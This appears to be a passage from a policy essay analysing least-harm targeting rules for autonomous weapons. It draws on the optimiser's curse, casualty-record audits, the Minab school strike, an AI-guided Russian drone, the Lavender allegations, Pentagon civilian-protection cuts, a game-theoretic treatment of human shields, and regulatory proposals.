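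The Pentagon disputes the last point. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, it says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Lewis told Defense Daily that predicted and actual damage differ, and that collecting statistics on the difference is practical and necessary. Better statistics might sometimes lead to less restraint, by revealing cases where the model predicts too many casualties and so prevents strikes that would have harmed nobody.

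In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the people who decided to attack had not expected to harm any civilians. If the predicted harm is zero, a least-harm rule has nothing to minimise, and changing the weights for injuries, ages or nationalities makes no difference.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if a developer removes every systematic error, so that the weapon's harm estimates are correct on average, choosing the option with the lowest estimate introduces a new systematic error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

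A weapon following a least-harm rule might have to choose among ten attacks that would each kill two people. Suppose its estimate of the deaths from each attack equals the true number plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The rule selects the attack with the lowest estimate, which will on average be about 1.5*s* below the true number. If *s* is 0.5 deaths, the estimate for the selected attack will average about 1.2 deaths, although the attack will kill two people.

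The gap grows with the number of options, averaging about 0.6*s* with two and 2.5*s* with a hundred. Longer lists of options are meant to protect civilians, and they do if the options really differ, but they also increase the chance of choosing an attack whose harm has been badly underestimated.

In this example, the extra harm comes from comparing the lowest estimate with a limit, not from choosing among the attacks, since all ten are equally bad. Suppose the weapon may attack only if it expects at most 1.5 deaths, a test all ten attacks should fail. A weapon that considered only one attack would wrongly approve it 16% of the time, while a weapon that considered all ten would wrongly approve at least one 82% of the time.

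A weapon can predict the harm from some attacks more accurately than from others, and this makes its choices worse as well as its forecasts. Suppose one attack would kill five people, and the weapon's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Another would kill six, but the weapon has a poor view of the area, so the standard deviation is 3. The second attack gets the lower estimate about 37% of the time. A rule that picks the attack with the lowest estimate therefore tends to direct attacks to places where the weapon has little information.

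There is a standard correction, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar attacks. If *m* is that average, *t* is the standard deviation of the true harms and *s* is that of the errors, then

corrected estimate = *m* + (*t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²)) × (estimate − *m*)

The correction barely changes an estimate when the errors are small. It changes the estimate most for an attack with a large *s*, which removes much of the advantage of being poorly observed. If all the attacks are equally harmful, *t* is zero, every corrected estimate equals *m*, and the curse disappears.

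To use the correction, a developer needs to know *m*, *t* and *s*, and can learn them only by comparing past predictions with what happened. The correction does not remove errors that all the options share. If an old map leaves out a block of flats, every attack in that street will look safer than it is.

### Auditing the official count

Those comparisons depend on accurate casualty records. Khan and Gopal tested the coalition's records in northern Iraq by visiting the sites of its airstrikes. They went house to house in three areas that IS had held, and used before-and-after satellite images to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They excluded buildings demolished or damaged in other ways, interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. According to their extract in Geographical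 Imaginations' *Those who don't count and those who can't count*, they also gave coalition analysts the coordinates and approximate dates of all 103 strikes they found.

Evidence on the ground showed that about one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data. The coalition recorded civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017).

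This ratio compares three inhabited areas with the whole of Iraq, including places where strikes may have endangered fewer people. Some of the 103 strikes may also have been Iraqi, although Khan found the same one-in-five rate among those identified as the coalition's. The count was probably too low, because the sample left out west Mosul, where the fighting was especially deadly, and nobody recorded the dead children of IS members, whose families had fled or been detained. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in this area than in some others.

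A separate comparison avoids the problem of matching areas. The 103 strikes killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. Twenty-one of the 75 died in strikes within 50 metres of a location in the coalition's own log.

A harm model trained on the official figures would predict that civilian deaths are very rare. It could match the records almost perfectly and still predict only a small fraction of the actual deaths. The deaths missing from the records are also unlikely to be a random sample, since an air force can count bodies in the open more easily than bodies under a collapsed roof.

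### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The death toll is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, gave 168 children and 14 teachers. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, so the account of what went wrong comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

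According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the building stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the building from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and children's markings in 2018. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but did so in a system separate from the targeting database.

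The officials also blamed staff who relied too heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources to help people select targets. Staff apparently expected it to detect outdated or conflicting information. The New Arab reports that three sources gave CNN a somewhat different account. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that people ignored them to save time. Both accounts may be true of different people. Better detection would help staff who expected the system to catch bad information, but not those who ignored its warnings.

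Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack itself. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian presence and look for less harmful ways to attack, and that none of their members reviewed the site.

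Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's report.

None of these reports suggests that Maven ran a least-harm rule, or that such a rule played any part in the strike. But if one had used the same record, which listed the building as military, the children inside would have added nothing to its harm score, whichever formula the designer had chosen for combining harms.

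A more cautious program would treat the record as uncertain. If it assigned a 2% chance that a site last checked years ago now held 150 civilians, it would add three expected deaths to the score. It might then schedule the strike for night, when a school would be empty, or request a new photograph. But someone would have to estimate that probability, and the best evidence would be how often old records had turned out to be wrong.

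### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without reaching the target its software had reportedly chosen, probably the station's propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

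The evidence that the drone chose its own target is good but incomplete. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian officials and specialists. The drone was one of about six that flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Specialists could read the terrain images and code on the computer, and said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. However, the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

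A missing antenna alone would not prove much, because Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also fly a programmed route to a fixed point, so the code is stronger evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told reporters that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

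The reports describe software that recognises objects and steers towards them, but they do not mention any estimate of casualties, let alone a least-harm rule. Better recognition would not have made this drone safer for civilians, because if it had found the propane tanks, the explosion might have killed more people. Testing its accuracy as a classifier would have revealed nothing about its effect on the people at the station.

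### Whether machines could do better

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept all of this evidence and reply that people made most of the mistakes. A machine can combine several sensors, watch a whole street while it tracks one vehicle, and recalculate the danger many times a second. It also has no life to protect, so it could always take the risk of giving another warning before it fires. In Iraq, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys often fired on drivers who seemed threatening, at distances far greater than self-defence required. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a soldier who had time to fire a second warning flare at an approaching car instead of shooting, and the driver stopped.

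This is a serious argument, and some of the proposed tools are close to practical use. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that warns operators when someone enters the target area, when a scene no longer matches the images used for the damage estimate, or when a drone has begun to follow the wrong vehicle. Another program would recognise the red cross and red crescent, and the Australian armed forces have already tested such a program in the field. All of these tools could make a strike less likely without having the power to fire.

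But people also work with machines and trust them, so the comparison is not simply between a frightened person and a calm machine. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls how the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew believed the label despite data that contradicted it. Removing the crew would have eliminated their fear, but also the last chance for someone to notice the error.

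To show that a machine predicts harm better than experienced crews, testers could start by giving both the same recorded scenes, from places neither has seen. Most of the vehicles and people should be civilian, as they are on most roads. The testers should report how many of the flagged targets were civilian, since overall accuracy can be high even when many of them are. They should also include old maps and mislabelled buildings, because a simulator with a perfect map could not reproduce the error at Minab.

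The next step could be to run the software during real operations without letting it fire. It would record its predictions before each strike, and investigators would compare them with what they found on the ground afterwards. If its predictions are accurate, about one in ten of the strikes it gave a 10% chance of killing a civilian will have killed one. The attacks it ranks as least harmful need a separate check, because the optimiser's curse can make its predictions for those attacks too low even when its predictions are accurate overall.

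Testers also need a reliable human record to compare with. If one in five strikes by humans kills a civilian, a new weapon needs 14 strikes in a row without a civilian death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If the human rate is one in 157, it needs about 470. The weapon's strikes would have to be similar in difficulty to the human ones, and someone would have to search the rubble after each one.

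Such records are scarce. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the campaigner Hehir (2026) argues for binding rules and reports that the American government, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, and that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

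## The rule over many strikes, and against an enemy who knows it

Even if a weapon passed every test of its predictions and always chose the attack that would harm the fewest civilians, civilian deaths over a whole war could still rise, because they also depend on the number of attacks.

An army that makes 100 strikes, with an average of two civilian deaths each, kills 200 civilians. If a new weapon halves the deaths per strike but the army makes three times as many strikes, it kills 300. Halving the deaths per strike lowers the total only if the army makes fewer than twice as many strikes as before.

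The number of strikes is likely to grow, because a more careful weapon makes more attacks permissible. An attack that would kill four people may be excessive, while the same attack with a smaller warhead would kill two and be permissible. Supporters of such weapons can answer that more strikes may end a war sooner. If strikes came three times as often, but each killed half as many people and the war lasted half as long, total deaths would be 3 × ½ × ½, or three quarters of what they were. The new strikes might also replace shelling that would have killed more people.

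American operations in Somalia show that deaths per strike can fall while total deaths rise. The investigative outlet ProPublica reports that conflict monitors recorded 21 strikes and 189 deaths there in 2024, then at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 2.9, while the total rose by 90%. These figures include fighters, so they don't show whether civilian deaths rose or fell.

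Strikes also affect one another. Suppose a second enemy vehicle is following the one at the crossing. If the weapon strikes the first vehicle at the bridge, the expected harm is 0.8 deaths, but the wreck blocks the bridge and sends the second vehicle through a market, where the least harmful strike kills three people, for a total of 3.8. Striking the first vehicle on the road kills one bystander but leaves the bridge open, so the weapon can strike the second vehicle there, for a total of 1.8. A least-harm rule applied strike by strike is what computer scientists call "greedy", because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead.

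Civilian deaths may also create more fighters to attack. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, estimated that each innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. At that rate, the bridge strike would kill two fighters and create eight. His figure is a rule of thumb, but the strike would leave the enemy with more fighters if each civilian death created more than 2.5.

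### Judging harm cumulatively

Sari describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the incidental harm an attack may be expected to cause. On that reading, 300 attacks that each stay under the ceiling are all lawful, however much harm they cause in total. The legal article *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018) reports agreement that the unit to assess is larger than a single strike but smaller than the opposite extreme.

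Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested in 2000 that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia was more cautious. It thought that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them, though one might compare all the civilian victims with the goals of the campaign.

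A research project at Georgetown Law argues that the law governs individual attacks and the decision to go to war, but does not adequately require anyone to consider how harm builds up over many attacks. This matters most when harm builds up unevenly. Suppose a town has four water pumps and needs two, and each strike destroys one pump. Everyone still has water after the first two strikes, so a program that scores each strike separately may record no harm to people. The third strike cuts off water to part of the town. The program would attribute all of that harm to the third strike, although that strike would have left everyone with water if the first two had not happened.

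A grant summary published by Trea proposes a standard of "strategic proportionality" that would require armies to weigh cumulative civilian harm against clearly defined strategic aims. Each attack would still have to pass its own test, which answers the common worry that cumulative assessment would let an army use many careful strikes to excuse a reckless one.

Experts who can't agree how many deaths destroying a headquarters would justify are unlikely to agree on the number for a whole war, and each side tends to think its own aims are vital. A fixed total would also be unfair to whoever came last. If a campaign had a limit of 100 deaths and earlier commanders had used 99 of them on minor targets, the next commander could not destroy a vital target if the strike would kill two people.

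An autonomous weapon could keep to its share of such a total without communicating with the other weapons. For example, a commander could divide a limit of 20 expected deaths among ten weapons, allowing each two. But a weapon that found no targets would leave its share unused, while another might have to forgo an important strike because it was expected to kill three people.

### Casualty limits

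Armies can also set a limit on civilian deaths for each class of target, like Zając's "price tags". People choose this limit, and it may affect total civilian deaths more than anything the weapon does to reduce harm. Suppose a weapon finds 100 enemy fighters of the same rank and works out the least harmful way to attack each. For 40 of them, that attack would kill no civilians. Each attack would kill two civilians for another 30 fighters, eight for another 20, and 18 for the last ten.

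| Limit per target | Attacks allowed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 220 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 |

The weapon minimises harm perfectly in every row. Raising the limit from 2 to 20 adds 30 attacks and 340 deaths.

The best-known allegations about such limits concern Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, described it as an AI targeting system that had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. People approved and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Two of Abraham's sources, in passages quoted by Common Dreams, said that in the early weeks of the war the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative that Lavender marked. *Why human agency is still central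 to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, also in +972 Magazine, reports that officials in some cases authorised killing hundreds of civilians for a single senior target.

The Israeli army disputes this account. In a response included in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some of the claims "baseless" and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and said its software is a tool that helps analysts manage information. In another statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the army denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes and said analysts must verify each target independently. It had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace".

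The alleged limits come from anonymous officers, and no published order exists for outsiders to check them against. If the officers are right, the limits would have restrained individual strikes but done little to restrain total deaths. A limit of 15 civilian deaths for each of 37,000 targets would permit 555,000 deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody alleges that the army planned this, and many strikes would kill far fewer civilians than the limit allows. But when software lengthens the list of targets, the same limit per target permits more deaths in total, even if nobody decides to tolerate more.

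### The American programme and its cuts

The United States had begun to build an organisation for tracking and reducing civilian harm across whole campaigns. The Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how the plan's specialists watched who entered and left a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would do. Some also acted as a "red team", assigned to argue against a proposed strike.

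The programme was unfinished when the cuts began. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the programme had made progress on all 11 of its objectives by February 2025, despite slow hiring and poor guidance from its steering committee. That month the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or greatly reducing the programme's main centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. By April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a formal decision, but the steering committee had stopped meeting and the Army had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm.

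According to The Intercept (2026), the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the whole programme fell from almost 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it had one when the war on Iran began.

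Officials have given several reasons:

- Hegseth wants "maximum lethality" and has expressed disdain for what he called "stupid rules of engagement", as Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports. He has also told a congressional committee that the military will soon have a new command for autonomous warfare.
- The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in a memo of February 2025.
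- Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, told the inspector general that the centre and the department's policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He maintained that the department was still obeying the law, because the centre had full-time staff.
- The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, blamed some of the disruption on restructuring and said the commitment to reducing harm remained, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).
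- A defence official said that the Maven targeting system offers a "better layer of protection", a claim that The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes.

Hegseth also let commanders approve strikes without permission from their superiors. Supporters of that change told The Washington Post that layers of approval had made the military miss chances to strike enemies and protect its troops (republished in Stars and Stripes, 2025).

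The redundancy argument has some merit, since the law of war and existing targeting procedures already require care. Critics of the programme added that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. But most of the commanders disagreed. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* describes a poll in which Hegseth offered them a 65% cut, a small central office or abolition. Nine chose the 65% cut, which kept the most staff, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong targets.

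Nobody can say how many lives the programme saved or would have saved. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set measures of the programme's effects, but the Pentagon disagreed. The database might have helped, but it had failed its early user tests.

In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with about 70 staff. Hegseth had not approved this by the end of August, according to Fadel and Bowman. They also report some 17,000 American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, and scores of incidents that deserve at least an initial review. Officially, one strike in 157 killed civilians in the earlier campaign in Iraq. At that rate, about 108 of the strikes on Iran would have killed civilians. At the rate of one in five that reporters found on the ground in Iraq, the number would be 3,400. Someone has to investigate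 the strikes to find out which figure is closer.

### An enemy who knows the rule

So far we have assumed that the enemy behaves the same way whatever rule the weapon follows. But an enemy who learns that a weapon avoids civilians has a reason to put fighters among them. We can model this as a simple game between an attacker, who programs the weapon, and a defender, who decides where to put the fighters.

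Suppose destroying a target is worth 3 to the attacker, and killing the civilians around it subtracts 4 for moral and political reasons. Keeping the target is worth 3 to the defender, and using civilians as shields subtracts 1, perhaps because the defender loses support. Each cell gives the attacker's result first.

| | Weapon spares shielded targets | Weapon attacks shielded targets |
|---|---|---|
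| Fighters kept apart from civilians | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Fighters placed among civilians | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If the weapon always spares shielded targets, the defender gains 2 by using shields and nothing by keeping fighters away from civilians, so the defender uses shields every time. Full protection brings more civilians close to fighters, where the weapon's mistakes and other weapons can harm them.

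If the weapon always attacks, human shields only lower the defender's score by 1, so the defender keeps its fighters away from civilians. A human attacker might struggle to make the threat to attack believable, because once the civilians are in place, attacking scores −1 and holding fire scores 0. A program can carry out the threat anyway. This is an argument for ruthless programming, and it works perfectly in the table because the weapon never has to carry out the threat.

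Real fighters are often among civilians for other reasons, such as living there. Let *e* be the share of cases in which this happens whatever the rule, and *C* the cost of killing the civilians. A weapon that always attacks then gives the attacker an average result of

3 − *Ce*

This beats the zero from full protection until *e* reaches 75% if *C* is 4, but only until *e* reaches 15% if *C* is 20. The civilians are not players in the game, and their deaths matter only through the value of *C* that the attacker chooses. The threat also fails if the defender gains more than 1 from the outrage over dead civilians. The defender then benefits from using shields under both rules, and the weapon kills the civilians without deterring anyone. A weapon that ignored civilians used as shields altogether would in any case break the law, which still protects them.

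A fixed discount on the weight of human shields raises the number a defender needs to protect a target. Suppose the rule allows two deaths for a target but counts each civilian used as a shield as half a person. Three hostages would protect the target at full weight, but the defender needs five at half weight and 21 at a tenth. The discount helps if the defender can't find that many people, although the weapon may kill the few who are there. If the defender can find them, the discount puts more people in danger. It also reduces the protection of neighbours whom nobody is using as shields, unless the weapon can tell them apart from hostages.

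Waiting can be better than either. If the weapon can follow a vehicle until it is alone, the defender has to keep civilians beside it all the time. Once the burden of doing that exceeds 3, using shields is no longer worthwhile for the defender, and nobody has died. Waiting works better against vehicles than against headquarters, and it doesn't work when the vehicle is about to attack a town.

The defender might also fake the presence of civilians. If the weapon estimates how many people are in a building by counting mobile phones, a bag of phones could protect an ammunition store. Using phones this way is much better than using hostages, but an attacker who discovers the trick may stop trusting phone counts, even when the phones belong to real families.

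### Secret and random rules

Even if the rule is kept secret, the defender can learn how many hostages are enough by watching what the weapon does. If the limit is a whole number from 0 to 15 and the weapon applies it strictly, four well-chosen tests will reveal it, because each test halves the range. The tests would put civilians in danger, but that may not deter a defender who uses hostages. The defender can also learn the rule from captured hardware. Ukrainian specialists have already read code from a Russian drone's computer.

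A random rule is harder to learn. Suppose the weapon attacks shielded targets with probability *q*. The defender's average gain from using shields is then

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

The defender stops benefiting from human shields only when *q* is above two thirds. At any lower probability, the defender keeps using them and the weapon kills some of them. With *q* at one half, the attacker's average result is −0.5, which is worse than never attacking a shielded target. A small amount of randomness therefore kills civilians without deterring the defender. A large amount requires threatening to kill civilians in most such cases, and choosing an attack at random does not make it lawful if its harm is excessive.

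A designer could keep the randomisation within the law, for instance by having the weapon pick a limit of one, two or three deaths at random when even three would be proportionate. The defender could no longer be sure that two hostages would prevent a strike, but might respond by taking four.

Secrecy and randomness both make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Voters and the people at risk can't object to a limit they don't know about, and the alleged Lavender limits became public only because officers spoke to a journalist. If the limit is random, an investigator who examines one strike can't tell whether the weapon followed its rule, since the weapon could have held fire on the same facts.

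An army could reduce this drawback by giving an independent auditor a sealed copy of the rule before using it, and by recording every random draw. The auditor could then check each strike against the rule without revealing the limit to the enemy. This works only if the auditor can see the records. When the DoD Inspector General evaluated the American civilian-harm programme, the policy office refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the programme's progress.

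## Limits placed on harm minimisation, and alternatives to it

An auditor can check whether a weapon followed its least-harm rule, but many critics object to the rule itself. Some would let a weapon minimise harm only after it has ruled out forbidden actions, or only when its assessment of the facts has high confidence. Others would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, ban those that target people, or have a person weigh the harms.

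### Prohibitions first

The simplest limit is to remove forbidden actions from the options and choose the least harmful of those that remain, much as the ethical governor did with the cemetery. This is attractive because no amount of prevented harm can justify a forbidden act. For example, a ban on attacking civilians would rule out shooting a pedestrian to block the road before anyone added up the expected deaths.

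The result for the four original options depends on how much the prohibition covers. In the table, a permanent injury counts as a fifth of a death.

| Forbidden | Options left | Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks aimed at civilians | A, B, C, D | B | 0.8 |
| Attacks certain to kill a civilian | B, C, D | B | 0.8 |
| Attacks that might kill a civilian | C, D | C | 1.2 |
| Attacks that might hurt a civilian | D | D | 1.5 |

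Stricter prohibitions can never lower the minimum expected harm, because they only remove options. Supporters of prohibitions can accept this. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints" on what anyone may do, so we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Prohibitions also have a practical advantage, since a flat ban on attacking hospitals, for example, works even when the casualty estimates are inaccurate.

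A ban still depends on correctly identifying what it protects. A ban on attacking schools would not have prevented the strike at Minab, where the targeting database was wrong. Bans that use probabilities have a further problem, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. Suppose a weapon may not attack if there is more than a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and two vehicles each have a 4% chance of being civilian. The weapon may destroy each in turn, but if the programmer treats the two strikes as one attack, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is 7.8% and the ban applies, even though the vehicles and the risks are the same.

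### Prohibitions that yield

Few people would keep a prohibition regardless of the consequences. The legal theorist Michael Moore defends threshold deontology, the view that a prohibition holds until the consequences of keeping it would be bad enough. Michael Walzer proposed a military version in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities was defensible while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, but not once that danger had passed.

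Suppose the weapon can only strike at the bridge or hold fire, and may not risk killing civilians unless holding fire would lead to at least ten expected deaths. The fighters still have a 30% chance of killing everyone in their path. With 33 townspeople in danger, holding fire means 9.9 expected deaths, so the weapon holds fire. With 34, it means 10.2, so the weapon strikes at the bridge, which lowers expected deaths to 0.8. Putting one more person in danger therefore makes the other 33 much safer. With only 33 in danger, raising the estimated risk from 30% to 31% would also make the weapon strike.

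The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argues that such thresholds are arbitrary. Instead of setting a threshold, a designer can multiply the harm the weapon does by a fixed factor, which makes the jump smaller. With a factor of three, the bridge scores 2.4, and the weapon strikes once more than eight townspeople are in danger. Expected deaths then drop by about 1.6 at that point instead of nine. But someone has to choose the factor, and an attacker who believes its survival is at stake will be tempted to choose a lower one. The legal ban on direct attacks on civilians avoids this problem because it has no threshold.

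### Holding fire when uncertain

Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers this duty, and the rule does not cover uncertainty about how many bystanders an attack will kill.

A designer could extend the idea to every estimate. In the table below, the chance of killing the eight people at the bridge is between 5% and 40%, the chance that the fighters attack the town is between 10% and 50%, and the weight of an injury is between 0.1 and 0.3.

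| Option | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: smaller charge | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| D: hold fire | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A programmer could describe either of two rules as cautious, though they lead to different choices. The first allows a strike only if its highest estimate is below the lowest estimate for holding fire. No strike passes, so the weapon holds fire, which has the highest central estimate of the four options. The second is meant to give the best guarantee against a bad result, so the weapon strikes now, because one death is the lowest figure in the last column.

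The first rule favours holding fire because only strikes have to pass a test. If the weapon holds fire and the fighters then kill five townspeople, those five are victims of a choice somebody programmed. Many people will still think the weapon should hold fire because they regard killing as worse than letting die, but that is a moral reason and doesn't follow from the uncertainty.

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should refuse to answer. If the penalty for an error is 1, it should refuse whenever its chance of error exceeds the penalty for refusing. A designer who assigns no penalty to holding fire will therefore get a weapon that fires only when it is certain. Any lower confidence threshold implies a penalty for holding fire, whether or not the designer has considered the townspeople.

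A weapon can wait for information without giving up the attack. Suppose an operator can find out, before the vehicle reaches the bridge, whether the fighters would kill anyone in the town. The weapon then strikes at the bridge only in the 30% of cases where they would. The expected harm is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 deaths, which is lower than for any of the four options. This is the best case for a cautious weapon, but it requires a working radio link, an operator with better information and enough road left before the bridge.

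### Places without civilians

If autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians, as Zając suggests for much air and naval combat, nobody has to compare harms to civilians. The army could not use such a weapon at the crossing. It would have to stop the vehicle some other way or let it through, and the townspeople's safety would depend on what it did instead.

Any claim that civilians will be absent is a prediction, and it becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is active. If one civilian vehicle strays into a stretch of desert every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that none appears is about 90% over one day and 37% over ten. A time limit therefore does much to keep the prediction reliable. The draft that states discussed in early September 2026 included limits of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*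 (2026) lists restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. According to the UN's transcript of the talks, the Red Cross noted that the draft set no specific maximum area or duration.

The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but returns to ordinary service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. But this restriction mainly reduces the risk of hitting the wrong object. People may still be near a military target, and even in a desert they may include wounded or surrendering soldiers.

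### A person who makes the judgement

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a founder of the campaign against autonomous weapons, separates two problems of proportionality. The "easy" problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that do the least collateral damage, and software can help with this. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to use lethal force at all in the circumstances. A least-harm rule addresses the easy problem, and Sharkey would leave the hard one to people.

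A person can make that judgement before the attack, for example by setting a casualty limit, or during it, by approving each strike. Delegations at the September talks disagreed about how much of it can be made in advance. Canada said people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Israel counted system design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon as ways of exercising human judgement. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would become remote or merely procedural.

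Singapore argued against requiring human involvement throughout, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross did not demand this either. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

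At the crossing, the weapon would choose the smaller charge if the commander had decided that morning that an injury counts as a tenth of a death, and the bridge if the commander had decided on a fifth. It would do the same arithmetic as before, but with a number that somebody had considered and could defend. An operator watching the road could instead choose without naming a number, and could notice something the program doesn't account for, such as children walking towards the bridge.

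A human decision gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't settle how many deaths are excessive, which experts disagree about. Approval also becomes a formality if an operator has only a minute for each target or trusts the screen, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

### A ban on targeting people

The most far-reaching proposal short of a complete ban would outlaw autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to prohibit systems triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control.

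The ICRC argues mainly that using such weapons would carry a significant risk of breaking the law in almost any realistic combat it can imagine. A soldier may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor would have to detect this at once. The ICRC adds that armed groups could acquire the weapons and that police forces could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

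Opponents can object that a weapon that targets tanks also kills the people inside without human approval, but a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter. A tank has a distinctive shape and heat signature, while a fighter and a farmer may differ only in what they intend to do. Banning only autonomous weapons that target people therefore removes the recognition task in which an error is most likely to kill a civilian. The ban also gives up whatever a more accurate weapon might have achieved against snipers or infantry, and leaves those targets to soldiers, mortars and bombs.

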